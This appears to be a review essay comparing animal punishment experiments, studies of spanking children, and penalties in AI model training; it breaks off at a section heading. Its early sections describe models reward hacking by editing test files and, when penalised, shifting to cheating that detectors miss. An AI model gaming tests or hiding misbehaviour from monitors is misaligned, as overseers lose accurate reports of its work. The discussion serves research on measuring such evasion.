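# Punishment, suppression and later behaviour: do training penalties reduce an AI model's misbehaviour or only its visible signs?

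## What the question is and how punishment and penalties are defined

Punishment can make a behaviour rarer, but psychologists have disagreed since the 1930s about whether it also weakens the tendency behind the behaviour. A common claim about children is that harsh punishment makes them obey immediately but leaves them more aggressive and less obedient later. Gershoff (2002), in *Corporal Punishment by Parents and Associated Child Behaviors and Experiences*, pooled earlier studies and found support for both parts of this claim: children whose parents used corporal punishment complied more in the moment, but they were also more aggressive and less likely to adopt moral rules as their own. The evidence for immediate obedience has since weakened. Gershoff, Goodman and colleagues (2018), in *The Strength of the Causal Evidence Against Physical Punishment of Children*, called it "equivocal" because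 the link lost statistical significance once a reanalysis accounted for how compliant the spanked and unspanked children had been at the start. The World Health Organization goes further in its fact sheet *Corporal punishment of children and health*, stating that the practice has no positive outcomes and increases behavioural problems over time.

People who train AI language models (programs that produce text or computer code in answer to a request) have a similar worry. During training they can lower a model's score whenever it produces a bad output. This makes the bad outputs that somebody notices rarer, but it may not reduce the others. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers penalised the cheating they could detect. That cheating became rarer, but the models ended up cheating at a high rate in ways that escaped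 detection.

Punishing children and penalising models are often compared because parents and developers want much the same thing. Gershoff (2010) points out in *More Harm Than Good* that parents hope a punishment will stop the child now and also that the child will behave later, in new situations, with nobody there to enforce anything. Developers need both too, since a model eventually leaves training and works for people who apply no penalties. But the evidence on animals, children and models comes from three separate literatures, and "punishment" means different things even in the first two.

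### Two meanings of punishment

Behavioural science defines punishment by its effect on behaviour. *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* (Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally, 2018) uses the word for the way undesirable outcomes suppress the behaviours that cause them. In the simplest experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food. Once it presses steadily, each press also brings a shock to its feet, and the rat presses less or stops. If the shock is so weak that the rat notices it but keeps pressing as before, the shock does not count as punishment under this definition.

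A punisher does not have to hurt. In *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*, Leaf, Cihon and colleagues (2021) imagine a driver who parks across two spaces and hears a passer-by call it inconsiderate. The remark is a punisher because the driver parks that way less often afterwards. *A Discussion of Positive Behavior Support and Applied Behavior Analysis* notes that even a kiss is a punisher if the person who receives it does less of whatever brought it on. Losing something pleasant can also punish behaviour, just as suffering something unpleasant can. Of the punishers used in animal laboratories, the loss of a reward is probably the most similar to a penalty in model training. By the same definition, a teacher's scolding can be the opposite of a punisher, when a bored pupil enjoys the attention and misbehaves more.

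Behavioural scientists do not all define punishment by its effect. Colombo dos Santos and de Carvalho Neto (2019), in *B. F. Skinner's evolving views of punishment*, distinguish that definition from a procedural one, found in Skinner's 1953 work, under which punishment is whatever adds an unpleasant event or takes away a pleasant one after a response. The definition by effect appears to be more common.

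Studies of children use something closer to the procedural definition, but add the parent's intention. Gershoff's 2002 review uses the sociologist Murray Straus's definition of corporal punishment: physical force intended to cause pain but not injury, in order to correct or control the child. WHO's *Corporal punishment of children* defines it as "any punishment in which physical force is used and intended to cause" some pain or discomfort, however light. Both definitions include force and purpose but don't require any change in behaviour, so a spanking that doesn't change the child's behaviour is still a punishment.

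"Spanking is an ineffective punishment" is a sensible finding in a study of children but close to a contradiction in behavioural science, which calls a consequence punishment only if it suppresses behaviour. The reverse claim, that animal research proves punishment effective, is partly true by definition, because events that suppressed nothing were not classed as punishment. Comparisons of success rates between the two literatures are therefore biased, since the studies of children include every spanking while the animal experiments include only the consequences that worked. Leaf and colleagues attribute the confusion partly to the word itself, which the general public associates with pain and retribution, although the technical definition includes neither.

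Under this technical definition, an event only has to make similar responses less probable *in similar situations* to be a punishment. A shock that stops a rat from pressing a lever in one cage is therefore a punishment even if it doesn't affect what the rat does in the next cage.

### How a language model is trained, and where penalties come in

A language model consists of a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which together turn text into a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Training adjusts the weights, usually in three stages. In the first stage, the model learns to continue text. Developers feed it an enormous collection of writing, and each adjustment makes the word that came next slightly more probable. The resulting model can imitate almost any kind of document but does not reliably follow instructions. In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning,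 developers therefore give it example answers to imitate.

Reinforcement learning, usually the last stage of training, does not use example answers. The model produces its own outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In GRPO, the version used in several of the experiments discussed here, the model answers the same prompt several times, and the procedure compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

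All of this depends on the score measuring the right thing, and often it measures something slightly different. In programming, for example, developers cannot read every solution, so they run automatic tests and reward whatever passes. A model can then raise its score either by writing a correct program or by editing the test file until the tests accept a wrong one. *Countdown-Code* (2026) presents a small training environment in which this can happen. Editing the tests is a case of reward hacking, which means earning a high training reward without doing the task as intended. The training procedure does not mark the tampered solution as inferior, so its high score makes similar solutions more common.

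The obvious remedy is a penalty, a number that developers subtract from the reward when an output is bad. The word describes what the developers do, and does not imply that the model suffers or that bad outputs become rarer. Experiments are needed to show whether a given penalty is also a punisher in the behavioural sense, meaning a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows less frequent.

To apply a penalty, developers need a detector, which is anything that flags outputs as bad. It can be a person, a test, a second model, or a classifier applied to the first model's internal activity. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes significant gains in ability to this technique. A detector can check these steps as well as the answer.

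Whether a penalty works depends partly on the detector that triggers it, and detectors vary widely in quality. In *Countdown-Code* a model can cheat only by editing a file, so comparing the files before and after catches the cheating. With that detector, a flat penalty pushed reward hacking below 20%, and the model kept improving at the real task. *hacktrace* (2026) reports results for a much cruder detector, a classifier that judged finished program files by the words in them. Late in training, 46% of the solutions that passed the tests were cheats, compared with 1.5% when the penalty used the detector that *hacktrace* proposes.

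### What a falling visible rate can mean

Suppose that 20% of a model's outputs are misbehaviour. This is the true rate. Suppose also that the detector flags 90% of that misbehaviour, which is its detection rate. What the developers see is the visible rate, the share of all outputs that the detector flags, and if the detector raises no false alarms it is simply the product:

visible rate = true rate × detection rate

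In this example, the rate is 18%. The developers add a penalty and train for a while, and the visible rate drops to 2%. The penalty may have reduced the misbehaviour itself or only its visible signs.

| | True rate | Detection rate | Visible rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the penalty | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Afterwards, if the model misbehaves less | 2.2% | 90% | 2% |
| Afterwards, if the detector misses more | 20% | 10% | 2% |

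Mixtures also fit the same figure, such as a true rate of 4% with a detection rate of 50%. Developers cannot distinguish these cases using the visible rate alone, however many outputs they run through the detector.

A detector with a measured detection rate of 90% can fall below that rate during training even if nobody alters it, because the rate also depends on the outputs it judges, and training changes those. A model can escape the penalty equally well by producing good work or by misbehaving in ways the detector misses, and reinforcement learning favours both. In *hacktrace*, if the crude classifier had been given one cheating and one honest solution from late in training, it would have rated the cheating one as more suspicious only 13 to 18% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

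The remedy is to check the outputs that the detector did not flag. In the example, a hundred unflagged outputs will most likely contain no misbehaviour if the model has improved, but about eighteen cases if the detector has stopped catching it. A careful reader could tell the difference in an afternoon, provided they can recognise the misbehaviour. Checking the flagged outputs is more natural, but it does not show how much misbehaviour the detector missed.

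Real detectors raise false alarms, which add to the product a second term equal to the share of good outputs multiplied by the rate at which the detector flags them. Two detectors in *hacktrace* gave 17% and 9% of honest, passing solutions a suspicion score above one half. If the threshold were set there, false alarms would far exceed a visible rate of 2%, and the penalty would fall on honest work too.

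### Three meanings of "underlying rate"

If we say that a penalty lowered a model's visible rate of misbehaviour but not its underlying rate, "underlying rate" can mean at least three things, and each needs a different test.

A reduction in misbehaviour can mean a fall in its true rate in the training setting, which is the quantity in the table. Researchers measure this rate by judging a random sample of outputs from that setting with a better detector that played no part in the penalty. In people, the corresponding problem is concealment. One reason corporal punishment may fail to instil morals, according to Gershoff's 2002 review, is that it may teach children "the desirability of not getting caught". Animal experiments like the one with the rat and the lever are useful on other points but add little on concealment, because the equipment records every press and the detection rate is effectively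 100%.

"Underlying rate" can also mean the rate of misbehaviour in other settings. A model may stop tampering with tests in its training's programming exercises but still do so in a customer's project, or cheat on tasks other than programming. Researchers can check for this by running the model on tasks and instructions that the penalised training did not include, and comparing it with a model trained without the penalty, since some misbehaviour may occur on them with or without the penalty.

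In animal research, renewal is the return of a suppressed behaviour when the surroundings change. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues describe how rats that learned to press a lever in one place, and were then punished for it in a second, resume pressing when they go back to the first place or enter a third they have never seen. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* explains this by supposing that the original link between lever and food survives, while the later learning that overrides it depends on the context. The nearest case in children is how they behave when their parents are away. In UT Austin's interview *To spank or not to spank*, Gershoff says that spanking did not increase compliance in that situation. This finding is hard to classify because a parent's absence both changes the setting and means that nobody detects misbehaviour. The child may be concealing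 the behaviour or may simply not connect the rule with the new setting. With models, researchers can vary the setting and the detector separately.

Finally, the phrase can mean how readily the misbehaviour returns. Developers often train a model further after penalising it, and the misbehaviour may come back. Durability is how well the suppression survives this further training. To measure it, researchers continue training without the penalty and record how long the misbehaviour takes to reach its old level. They then compare that with how long a model that never had the habit takes to reach the same level. If the penalised model gets there much sooner, the penalty did not fully remove the habit.

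Skinner drew a similar distinction in 1938, according to Colombo dos Santos and de Carvalho Neto. He separated the current strength of a response, measured in practice by its rate, from its "reserve", the stock of responses that past rewards had built up and that the animal would still make after the rewards stopped. Punishment could lower the rate either by shrinking the reserve or by holding responses back while leaving the reserve intact. Skinner tested this with a lever that slapped the rat's paw. He then counted all the responses the rat made once they no longer produced food, found the total unchanged, and concluded that the slap had acted through an emotional state. Skinner himself said the reserve was only a convenient way of grouping results, and a slap is mild compared with a strong electric shock.

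The corresponding phenomenon in animals is the recovery of a behaviour once punishment stops. Estes reported in 1944 that responding rose again after shocks ended. According to *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment*, this result helped persuade many that punishment suppresses behaviour only indirectly and temporarily. The parallel with models is limited because a model's weights stay fixed between training runs, so the passage of time alone cannot bring back a behaviour. Recovery also varies among animals. Solomon (1964) listed complete, partial and no observable recovery as possible outcomes for a behaviour first established by reward, and an experimenter could produce any of them by changing the intensity of the punisher, other things being equal.

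## How punishment suppresses behaviour in animals and when the behaviour returns

Animal experiments can show more clearly than studies of children whether punishment removes a behaviour or only suppresses it, because the experimenter controls the reward, the punishment and the surroundings. They are also one source of the popular idea that punishment works only for a while, which is fairly accurate for mild punishment but not for severe punishment. Even when a punished behaviour seems to have gone, it can return in a different place.

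### What the rat learns

In a standard experiment, a hungry rat goes into a small chamber with a lever, a food cup and a floor of metal bars. For several days, pressing the lever occasionally delivers a food pellet. Experimenters usually deliver the pellets irregularly, for example by rewarding the first press after a wait that averages thirty seconds. A rat that cannot predict the next pellet presses steadily, which makes a later fall easy to see. The experimenter then makes some or all presses also deliver a brief shock through the floor, while the food keeps coming as before. Pressing soon drops, and it may stop altogether.

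The rat may press less because it has learned that pressing brings shock, which psychologists call instrumental learning. Or it may have learned that the chamber is frightening, which they call Pavlovian learning. A frightened rat freezes and does less of everything, including pressing. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues point out that both kinds of learning affect any punishment experiment, and that you can't tell from the fall in pressing which one caused it. The difference matters to anyone who wants to stop one particular behaviour, because a rat that is only afraid of the chamber hasn't learned which behaviour to stop.

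To distinguish fear of the chamber from knowledge of what brings the shock, researchers usually add a second lever that also earns food but never brings shock. A rat that fears the chamber should press both levers less, whereas a rat that knows what brings the shock should avoid only the punished lever. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and McNally ran this experiment in 2015 with retractable levers, and *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* summarises the results. In the first punishment sessions, the rats froze when either lever appeared. In later sessions they froze less, pressed the punished lever less, and pressed the safe lever more.

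To test whether rats avoid a punished lever only because they fear the spot where it is, some experimenters have used a single lever that the rat can either press or lift, and punished only one of the two movements. If the rat stops making the punished movement but keeps making the other, fear of the location can't be the reason.

The rat seems to be afraid at first, and then the fear fades. As it presses the lever less, it receives fewer shocks, so the sights and sounds of the chamber stop predicting them, but the rat still knows that pressing the lever brings shock. According to Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues, once an animal has learned which response brings shock, it shows little freezing or raised fur and is more likely to start the response and then stop.

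### The early experiments on recovery

The claim that punishment merely postpones behaviour owes a lot to Skinner's small 1938 experiment with a paw-slapping lever. According to *Effect of Baseline VI on Operant Extinction Preceded by Punishment in Rats*, Skinner used eight rats and two 120-minute sessions without food. One group received slaps during only the first ten minutes and had caught up with the others by the end of the second session.

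Estes (1967), in *Outline of a Theory of Punishment*, looked back at this work and thought the punishers had been too weak for the results to be conclusive. Skinner's slap was very mild, and the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who had concluded in the 1930s that punishment does not directly weaken habits, had mostly just told people their answers were wrong. Estes used electric shock to test whether a severe punisher would have effects as large and uniform as those of reward. At first it seemed to, because the shock reliably suppressed pressing, and a stronger shock or a longer period of punishment made the suppression deeper and longer. Estes began to think that punishment was simply the opposite of reward.

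The recovery of the punished response changed Estes's mind. In one of the experiments he published in 1944, rats were trained to press a lever for food, some for one hour and others for five. The food then stopped for all of them. For the first forty minutes without food, the rats in the punished groups received a shock for every press. On each of the next four days, every rat spent an hour in the chamber with neither food nor shock. The unpunished rats pressed less each day, as expected. The punished rats pressed very little during the punishment but then recovered. Those with one hour of training came to press as often as the unpunished rats, and those with five hours came to press more often.

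Estes reasoned that if the shock had only sped up the loss of the habit, the punished rats' responding should have kept declining and could never have overtaken that of the others. The overtaking is weaker evidence than it looks, because the unpunished rats in this comparison had only one hour of training, and rats with five hours probably had a stronger habit to lose anyway. This objection does not apply to the recovery of the one-hour group.

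Estes suspected that the punished rats had mainly been afraid of the chamber. To test this, he punished lever pressing in two groups of rats for ten minutes. One group then spent two hours in the chamber with the lever removed, while the other stayed out of it. With no lever to press, the rats in the chamber could learn only that the place had become safe. When the lever returned, their pressing recovered much faster than the other group's.

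Another of Estes's experiments supported the same conclusion. *The Varied Effects of Punishment on Behavior* (Church, 1963) describes how Estes gave rats shocks about every thirty seconds for ten minutes, timed so that none came during or just after a press. These shocks suppressed pressing about as much as shocks triggered by pressing. If this were generally true, what Estes had called punishment would involve almost no learning about the response.

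Later experiments with better controls gave a different result. In a yoked design, the experimenter pairs each punished rat with a partner and shocks the partner whenever the punished rat earns a shock, whatever the partner is doing, so both get the same number of shocks at the same times. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* reports that in two such experiments, shocks that depended on pressing suppressed pressing for food or cocaine, while yoked shocks had no effect on it. The results probably differ because Estes's shock session lasted only ten minutes, the period when fear of the surroundings is strongest. Church had already concluded from the evidence available in 1963 that a shock suppresses a response more if it depends on that response.

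A different explanation for the recovery that Estes saw is that the shocks were a reliable sign to the rats that no food was coming. His shocks began just when the food stopped, so once they ended, the rats had reason to try the lever again. Shahan, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment*, trace this suggestion to a 1966 chapter by Nathan Azrin and William Holz. To examine it, they included rats that received food and shock together from the start, so a shock did not mean that food was absent.

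If Azrin and Holz were right, the recovery shows little about whether pain weakens a habit. But their explanation is probably incomplete, because the recovery was smaller after strong shocks than after weak ones, as Estes pointed out. If shocks acted only as a sign, any shock a rat could clearly feel should work equally well, and the recovery should be about the same at any strength.

Estes knew in 1944 that fear of the chamber could not explain everything either, because recovery could be delayed indefinitely after long and severe punishment. He therefore added a second mechanism, in which the rat learns to withdraw from the lever, and this interferes with pressing. By 1967 he thought this was the weak part of the theory, because rats are often slow to learn specific movements that avoid a shock, yet the same kind of shock quickly suppresses pressing in almost every animal.

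### Severity, timing and the kind of behaviour

A character in Skinner's 1948 novel *Walden Two* says that punishing an act does not make it less likely in the long run. Solomon (1964), in *Punishment*, quotes this line and calls the general belief a legend without enough evidence. His main argument is that the effect of a shock depends on its strength. Between about 0.1 and 4 milliamperes, the effect ranges from arousal, which can even make an animal respond more, to suppression with no observable recovery, so experimenters who used different currents were bound to disagree. Solomon admits that he has overstated some of his case, but still holds that Skinner's position is at best correct only under certain conditions.

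Erling Boe and Russell Church tested this in 1967 with a plan much like Estes's, but gave different groups of rats shocks of different strengths. The food stopped, and for fifteen minutes early in the first session the rats could also receive shocks for pressing. The rats then had repeated sessions with neither food nor shock. Those that had received mild or moderate shocks began to press again, but did not make up for the presses they had missed. Those that had received the strongest shock hardly pressed again. These results contradict Skinner's idea that animals have a fixed reserve of responses that punishment can delay but not reduce. If he were right, all the groups would have made the same total number of presses.

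Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues describe the same pattern in their 2018 review. Mild and moderate punishers partly suppress a behaviour, and the effect sometimes weakens as the animal gets used to them. Severe punishers suppress it completely and permanently, although "permanently" can only mean for as long as the animals were tested.

The popular summary also fails to distinguish two ways in which suppression can fade. A behaviour may return after the punishment stops, as in Estes's experiments, or while the punishment continues. In 1966 Howard Rachlin reported that pigeons' behaviour recovered fully although mild shocks continued, according to an abstract reprinted by the website Behaviorist Book Club. Stronger shocks allow less recovery of this kind. In an experiment with 33 rats, stronger shocks reduced average pressing more and suppressed it completely after fewer shocks, according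 to another abstract reprinted on the site.

An average can also hide differences between individual animals. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues describe a large experiment by Marchant and others in which every rat received a shock of the same fixed strength. The rats fell into two distinct groups, one sensitive to the punishment and one not. When the experimenters raised the shock strength during the experiment, the groups differed less.

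Solomon lists several other conditions that make punishment more or less effective, and some of them matter as much as strength:

- **Delay.** A shock suppresses a response better if it follows closely.
- **History with the punisher.** Animals adapt to shock, so an experimenter who starts weak and slowly increases the current gets less suppression than one who begins at full strength.
- **Alternatives.** If the rat has another way to get the food, even a weak shock can keep it off the punished route for a very long time.

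In their 1966 chapter, Azrin and Holz made similar recommendations about the intensity and immediacy of punishment and about alternatives to the punished behaviour. Solomon thought that in many of the experiments where suppression proved temporary, the animal could only risk a shock or go hungry.

The effect of a shock also depends on whether it comes before or during eating. A shock that arrives while a cat is eating can make it refuse food until it starves. If the shock comes first and signals that food is available, the cat may begin to eat within five seconds, apparently with its appetite intact. A similar effect may unintentionally weaken punishment in ordinary lever experiments. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues note that a rat feels the shock at once but has to go to the food cup to eat, so the shock regularly comes just before food and may become less unpleasant.

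The effect of a shock also depends on the behaviour it punishes, so it can't be predicted from the shock alone. Solomon was surprised to find that eating is unusually easy to suppress, and that moderate shocks have permanently stopped dogs and cats from eating in the experimental setting. By contrast, shocking an animal for something it originally learned to do to escape or avoid a shock tends to strengthen that behaviour, at least at first.

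### Renewal

Unlike most experiments on severity, renewal experiments move the animal between chambers that look, feel and smell different. A rat first learns to press a lever for food in chamber A. In chamber B, pressing still earns food but also brings an occasional shock. The experimenter then tests the rat in both chambers, with neither food nor shock, and compares how often it presses in each.

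In 2015, Mark Bouton and Scott Schepers trained female rats to press a lever for food in one chamber, A, and then gave them shocks for pressing in another, B. Pressing fell quickly in B but returned when the rats were put back in A. In a further experiment, pressing also returned in a third chamber, C, where the rats had never earned food or received shocks for pressing.

The return of pressing in C is more informative than its return in A. A rat that presses again in A might have recognised the place where pressing was rewarded without shocks, but it has no such reason to press in C. The result suggests that what the rat learned first carries over to new places more readily than what it learned later, so the rat learns not to press in chamber B rather than not to press anywhere.

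Fear of chamber B probably does not explain why the rats stopped pressing there and started again once they were out, because the yoked rats received the same shocks in B and did not show the same suppression. Bouton and Schepers also ran a neater test with two responses. Their rats learned one response in A and were punished for it in B, and they learned the other in B and were punished for it in A, so both chambers had delivered food and shocks. Each response returned only in the chamber where it had gone unpunished. The suppression was therefore specific to a particular response in a particular place.

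Marchant and colleagues had introduced a version of this design in 2013, with alcohol in place of food. They wanted a better laboratory model of relapse in people, who usually stop drinking because of the consequences and not because alcohol is unavailable. Rats learned to press for alcohol in A, and in B some of the rewarded presses also brought a shock. The final test, thirty minutes in each chamber, included 15 punished rats, 11 unpunished rats and 8 rats that had received shocks at random. The punished rats sought alcohol again in A. According to *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment*, the random shocks did not change how much alcohol the rats took in B, which again suggests that the punished rats had learned about the lever and were not just frightened. Later experiments found the same return with cocaine.

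Most of this work uses rats. In *Examining the predictive validity of alcohol‐seeking following punishment‐imposed abstinence in mice*, Tran, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2025) applied the punishment procedure to mice, which also gave up alcohol when it came with a shock.

Drugs, like a change of place, can bring a punished behaviour back. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues report that rats that had stopped taking opioids under punishment started again after an injection of an opioid or a benzodiazepine.

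Behaviour that returns through renewal may be weaker than it was originally. Benavides, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, measured this in six rats, although they suppressed pressing by withholding the reward, not by punishment. The rats had pressed between 3 and 20 times a minute in A, and by the end of six sessions without reward in B most were pressing less than once every two minutes. In their first session back in A, they pressed at only 5 to 25% of their original rate, and after two sessions they had almost stopped. Tests like this probably understate how much the behaviour would return outside the laboratory, because pressing earned nothing during the test, and a rat that still found the reward would have a reason to continue.

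### Punishment compared with extinction

Withholding the reward until a behaviour declines is called extinction. During extinction, a rat's lever stops producing food, whereas a punished rat has to learn to hold back while the lever still produces it. Psychologists have long known that extinction does not simply erase a habit. In *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011) extinguished rats' lever pressing in one chamber and saw it return in the chamber where the rats had learned it. It also returned in new chambers, even when the rats had learned and lost the habit in the same place.

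Bouton's laboratory later compared punishment and extinction directly, using male rats and the same training for every group. After six days of pressing for food in chamber A, 12 rats were punished in chamber B with occasional half-second shocks of 0.5 milliamperes, 8 underwent extinction there (pressing no longer earned food), and 12 received yoked shocks, which did not depend on their own pressing. Extinction reduced pressing faster on the first day, but after four days the punished rats were pressing less than the others. The yoked rats pressed less at first and then returned to their old rate. In the final test, pressing recovered to the same extent in the punished and extinguished rats when they returned to A. The yoked rats pressed equally in both chambers.

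Waiting had a similar effect to moving. Another group of rats learned to press, underwent either punishment or extinction in the same chamber, and then spent a week in their home cages. When they returned, pressing had partly recovered, with no clear difference between the two procedures.

The procedures had different effects once pressing earned food again without any shock. Extinguished rats took up pressing much faster than they had when they first learned it, while punished rats progressed at about the same rate as in their original training. Punishment can't have erased the habit, despite this slow relearning, because rats punished in the same way had pressed again as soon as they returned to A. The experimenters' explanation is that extinguished rats had learned to hold back when no food was coming, so the return of food changed their situation, whereas punished rats had learned to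 hold back while food was coming, so its return changed much less.

This limits what can be concluded from the measure of durability described earlier, which compares how quickly a suppressed behaviour returns with how quickly a beginner learns it. Fast relearning is good evidence that some of the original learning survived, but slow relearning is not good evidence that it was all erased, because the suppression may also have survived and slowed the behaviour's return.

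### What recovery shows about the original learning

When a punished rat presses again in A or C, it must be using something it learned before the punishment, since nothing that happened in B taught it to press there. In these cases, neither punishment nor extinction erased the original learning. It is harder to say how much of that learning survived. A low rate of pressing in a test without food could reflect a weakened habit, or an intact one that the rat quickly abandons when no food comes.

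Suppression without recovery is even more ambiguous. Solomon asked how anyone could tell whether punishment had weakened a habit or other behaviour had just replaced it, and he thought Thorndike could not have known. A rat that no longer presses the lever can't find out that the shocks have stopped, so it may never press again even if its original learning is intact.

Boe and Church's result and the renewal results are also compatible, because the experiments were run under different conditions. Boe and Church's strong shocks stopped the rats pressing for good, but the rats were not tested in a new place. Bouton's laboratory moved the rats, but used moderate shocks that followed only some of the presses. Neither set of experiments shows whether a response that severe punishment has stopped completely in one place would return in another.

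## Physical punishment of children, immediate obedience and later aggression

Researchers can't assign children to years of spanking, so most of what psychologists know about punished children comes from comparing families that already differ. These comparisons can't easily show whether spanking makes children aggressive or aggressive children provoke more spanking. Immediate obedience is easier to test by experiment, but the evidence from a few small trials that spanking works in the short term is weaker than people usually assume.

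### What the 2002 meta-analysis found

Gershoff's 2002 review is a common source for both halves of the popular claim. It is a meta-analysis, which averages the results of earlier studies and gives larger studies more weight. Gershoff found 88 usable studies spanning 62 years, with 36,309 participants in total, and calculated a separate average for each of 11 outcomes.

The studies measured aggression on different scales, so Gershoff converted each result into a standardised effect size called d. For a study that compares two groups,

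d = (average of the punished group − average of the unpunished group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary from child to child. By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.36 for aggression means that the average punished child is more aggressive than about 64% of unpunished children. Many of the studies had no unpunished group and instead correlated how often parents used punishment with how the child behaved. A correlation, r, can be converted to d, which is about twice r when r is small.

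| Outcome | d | Studies | Participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate compliance | 1.13 | 5 | 170 |
| Moral internalisation | −0.33 | 15 | 2,285 |
| Aggression in childhood | 0.36 | 27 | 12,326 |
| Aggression in adulthood | 0.57 | 4 | 2,402 |

Moral internalisation means adopting society's values as one's own. Gershoff's measures included long-term compliance, guilt after misbehaving and making amends to people the child had hurt, so it is the closest of the 11 outcomes to later obedience. Thirteen of the 15 studies linked punishment with less internalisation. One of the two exceptions had a d of 4.44 in the opposite direction, large enough to pull the average noticeably towards zero.

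The result for childhood aggression is the most consistent of the four, because all 27 studies found an effect in the same direction. The larger figure for adults is weak evidence that the effect grows with time, because it depends heavily on one study of 1,536 people (d = 0.77) that asked adults to remember how their parents had punished them. Ferguson (2013), in *Spanking, corporal punishment and negative long-term outcomes*, warns that such memories may reveal more about a person's present state of mind than about the past. Only one of the four adult studies followed children forward in time, and its d was 0.36.

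### The evidence for immediate obedience

Of the outcomes in Gershoff's review, immediate compliance had the largest effect and was measured in the fewest participants. Most studies presented as measuring it use parents' reports of how often they spank and how obedient their child generally is. Those reports do not show what happened after any particular spanking. Gershoff included only the five studies she found that recorded the child's response to a specific punishment.

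The largest of these, a 1973 experiment with 80 boys whose average age was 15, had a d of 1.47. Another, which relied on parents' reports about 14 toddlers, had a d of 0.80. The other three were trials with young children whose families had sought help for severe behaviour problems, and their d values were 3.39, −0.01 and −0.25. An average of such different numbers doesn't describe any of the studies well. Gershoff pointed out this inconsistency and advised caution, although in 2002 opponents and defenders of spanking still generally agreed that it made children comply at once.

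The three trials tested spanking as a way to enforce time-out. *Researchers find major flaws in the historical clinical trials* (Dolan, 2026) describes a new analysis by Leslie Atkinson and colleagues of these trials and a fourth. All four appeared between 1981 and 1990 and involved disobedient children aged two to six. A mother gave an instruction, such as to pick up a toy, and put the child on a chair for refusing. If the child left the chair, the researchers had assigned her to spank the child, hold the child on the chair, put the child in a room behind a plywood barrier, or let the child go without penalty. Each condition had only four, eight or nine mother-child pairs.

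In the 1981 trial, which had a d of 3.39, the spanked children also spent much more time on the chair than the others. Gershoff's strongest result for obedience may therefore be partly due to longer time-outs. The values near zero in the other two trials mean that spanking produced no more obedience than the alternatives did, though all the methods may have worked.

The dispute over these trials therefore depends on what spanking is compared with. According to PsyPost's *Does spanking harm child development*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Robert Larzelere, a long-standing critic of the case against spanking, and three colleagues found that two open-handed swats enforced time-out significantly better than letting the child leave it. Atkinson's team made the same comparison with 34 pairs from two trials and found no significant difference. According to Dolan, the team also objects that some earlier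 reviews measured how much the spanked children changed instead of comparing them with unspanked children at the end. This loses the benefit of random assignment and exaggerates the effect.

Both sides agree that a brief stay in a room can work at least as well as spanking. Larzelere told PsyPost that the two worked equally well on average, although the clinic's researchers doubted that rooms in ordinary homes would be as suitable. Atkinson's team found that children were more disruptive during time-out when their mothers spanked them than when their mothers put them in a room.

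Atkinson concludes that no experimental evidence currently supports the effectiveness of spanking, but experiments have not shown it to be ineffective either. The new analysis covers 68 pairs, and its margins of error include both a useful benefit and none. The trials also tested only instructions to do something, whereas parents mostly spank to make a child stop doing something. A child who readily obeys one kind of instruction may not obey the other.

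In 2016 Gershoff and Andrew Grogan-Kaylor published a second meta-analysis, which changed the usual account of short-term obedience. According to a summary by Florida Tech, it covered 75 studies and 160,000 children and found no association between spanking and immediate defiance. In the University of Texas at Austin's *Risks of harm from spanking confirmed by researchers* (2016), Gershoff says that spanking was not associated with more immediate or long-term compliance. But the 160,000 children are the total across all outcomes, and very few studies have recorded what a child does straight after a spanking. The 2016 result removes the support that the figure of 1.13 seemed to give for immediate obedience, but it is weak evidence that spanking has no immediate effect. Gershoff later described the evidence as "equivocal", which seems about right.

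### How spanking could predict aggression without causing it

The link between physical punishment and later aggression has been studied in far more children than the link with immediate obedience, but the studies are mostly correlational. Parents spank badly behaved children more, and these children are more likely to be aggressive years later whatever their parents do. This would produce an association even if spanking had no effect on later aggression.

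To see how, imagine 400 children, half of them easy and half difficult, in a world where spanking has no effect on anyone. Parents spank 75% of the difficult children and 25% of the easy ones. Five years later, 50% of the difficult children and 10% of the easy ones are aggressive, whether or not their parents spanked them.

| | Easy children | Difficult children | Aggressive five years later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
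| Spanked | 50 | 150 | 5 + 75 = 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Not spanked | 150 | 50 | 15 + 25 = 40 of 200 (20%) |

The spanked children are twice as likely to become aggressive, purely because more of them were difficult to begin with.

If researchers knew which children were difficult, they could compare spanked and unspanked children within each type, and the association would disappear. In practice, they have to rely on something like a questionnaire. Suppose it misclassifies one child in five. Among the children classified as easy, 27% of the spanked and 13% of the unspanked become aggressive. Among those classified as difficult, the figures are 47% and 33%. The gap has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 14, but spanking still causes none of it. Statisticians call this residual confounding, and it is the main reason critics remain unconvinced by studies that control for earlier behaviour.

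Differences between families can mislead in the same way. Gershoff gives the example of inconsistent discipline, which might lead to both more spanking and worse behaviour. If a mother reports both how often she spanks and how her child behaves, her mood or her opinion of the child may also affect both answers, making spanking and behaviour seem more closely related than they are.

Controlling for earlier behaviour can also hide a real effect. In one survey that Gershoff cites, 94% of American parents had spanked their child by the time the child was three or four. If spanking had made some children more aggressive before a study began, their first aggression scores would reflect that, and adjusting for those scores would remove that part of the effect from the result.

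### How far the association shrinks

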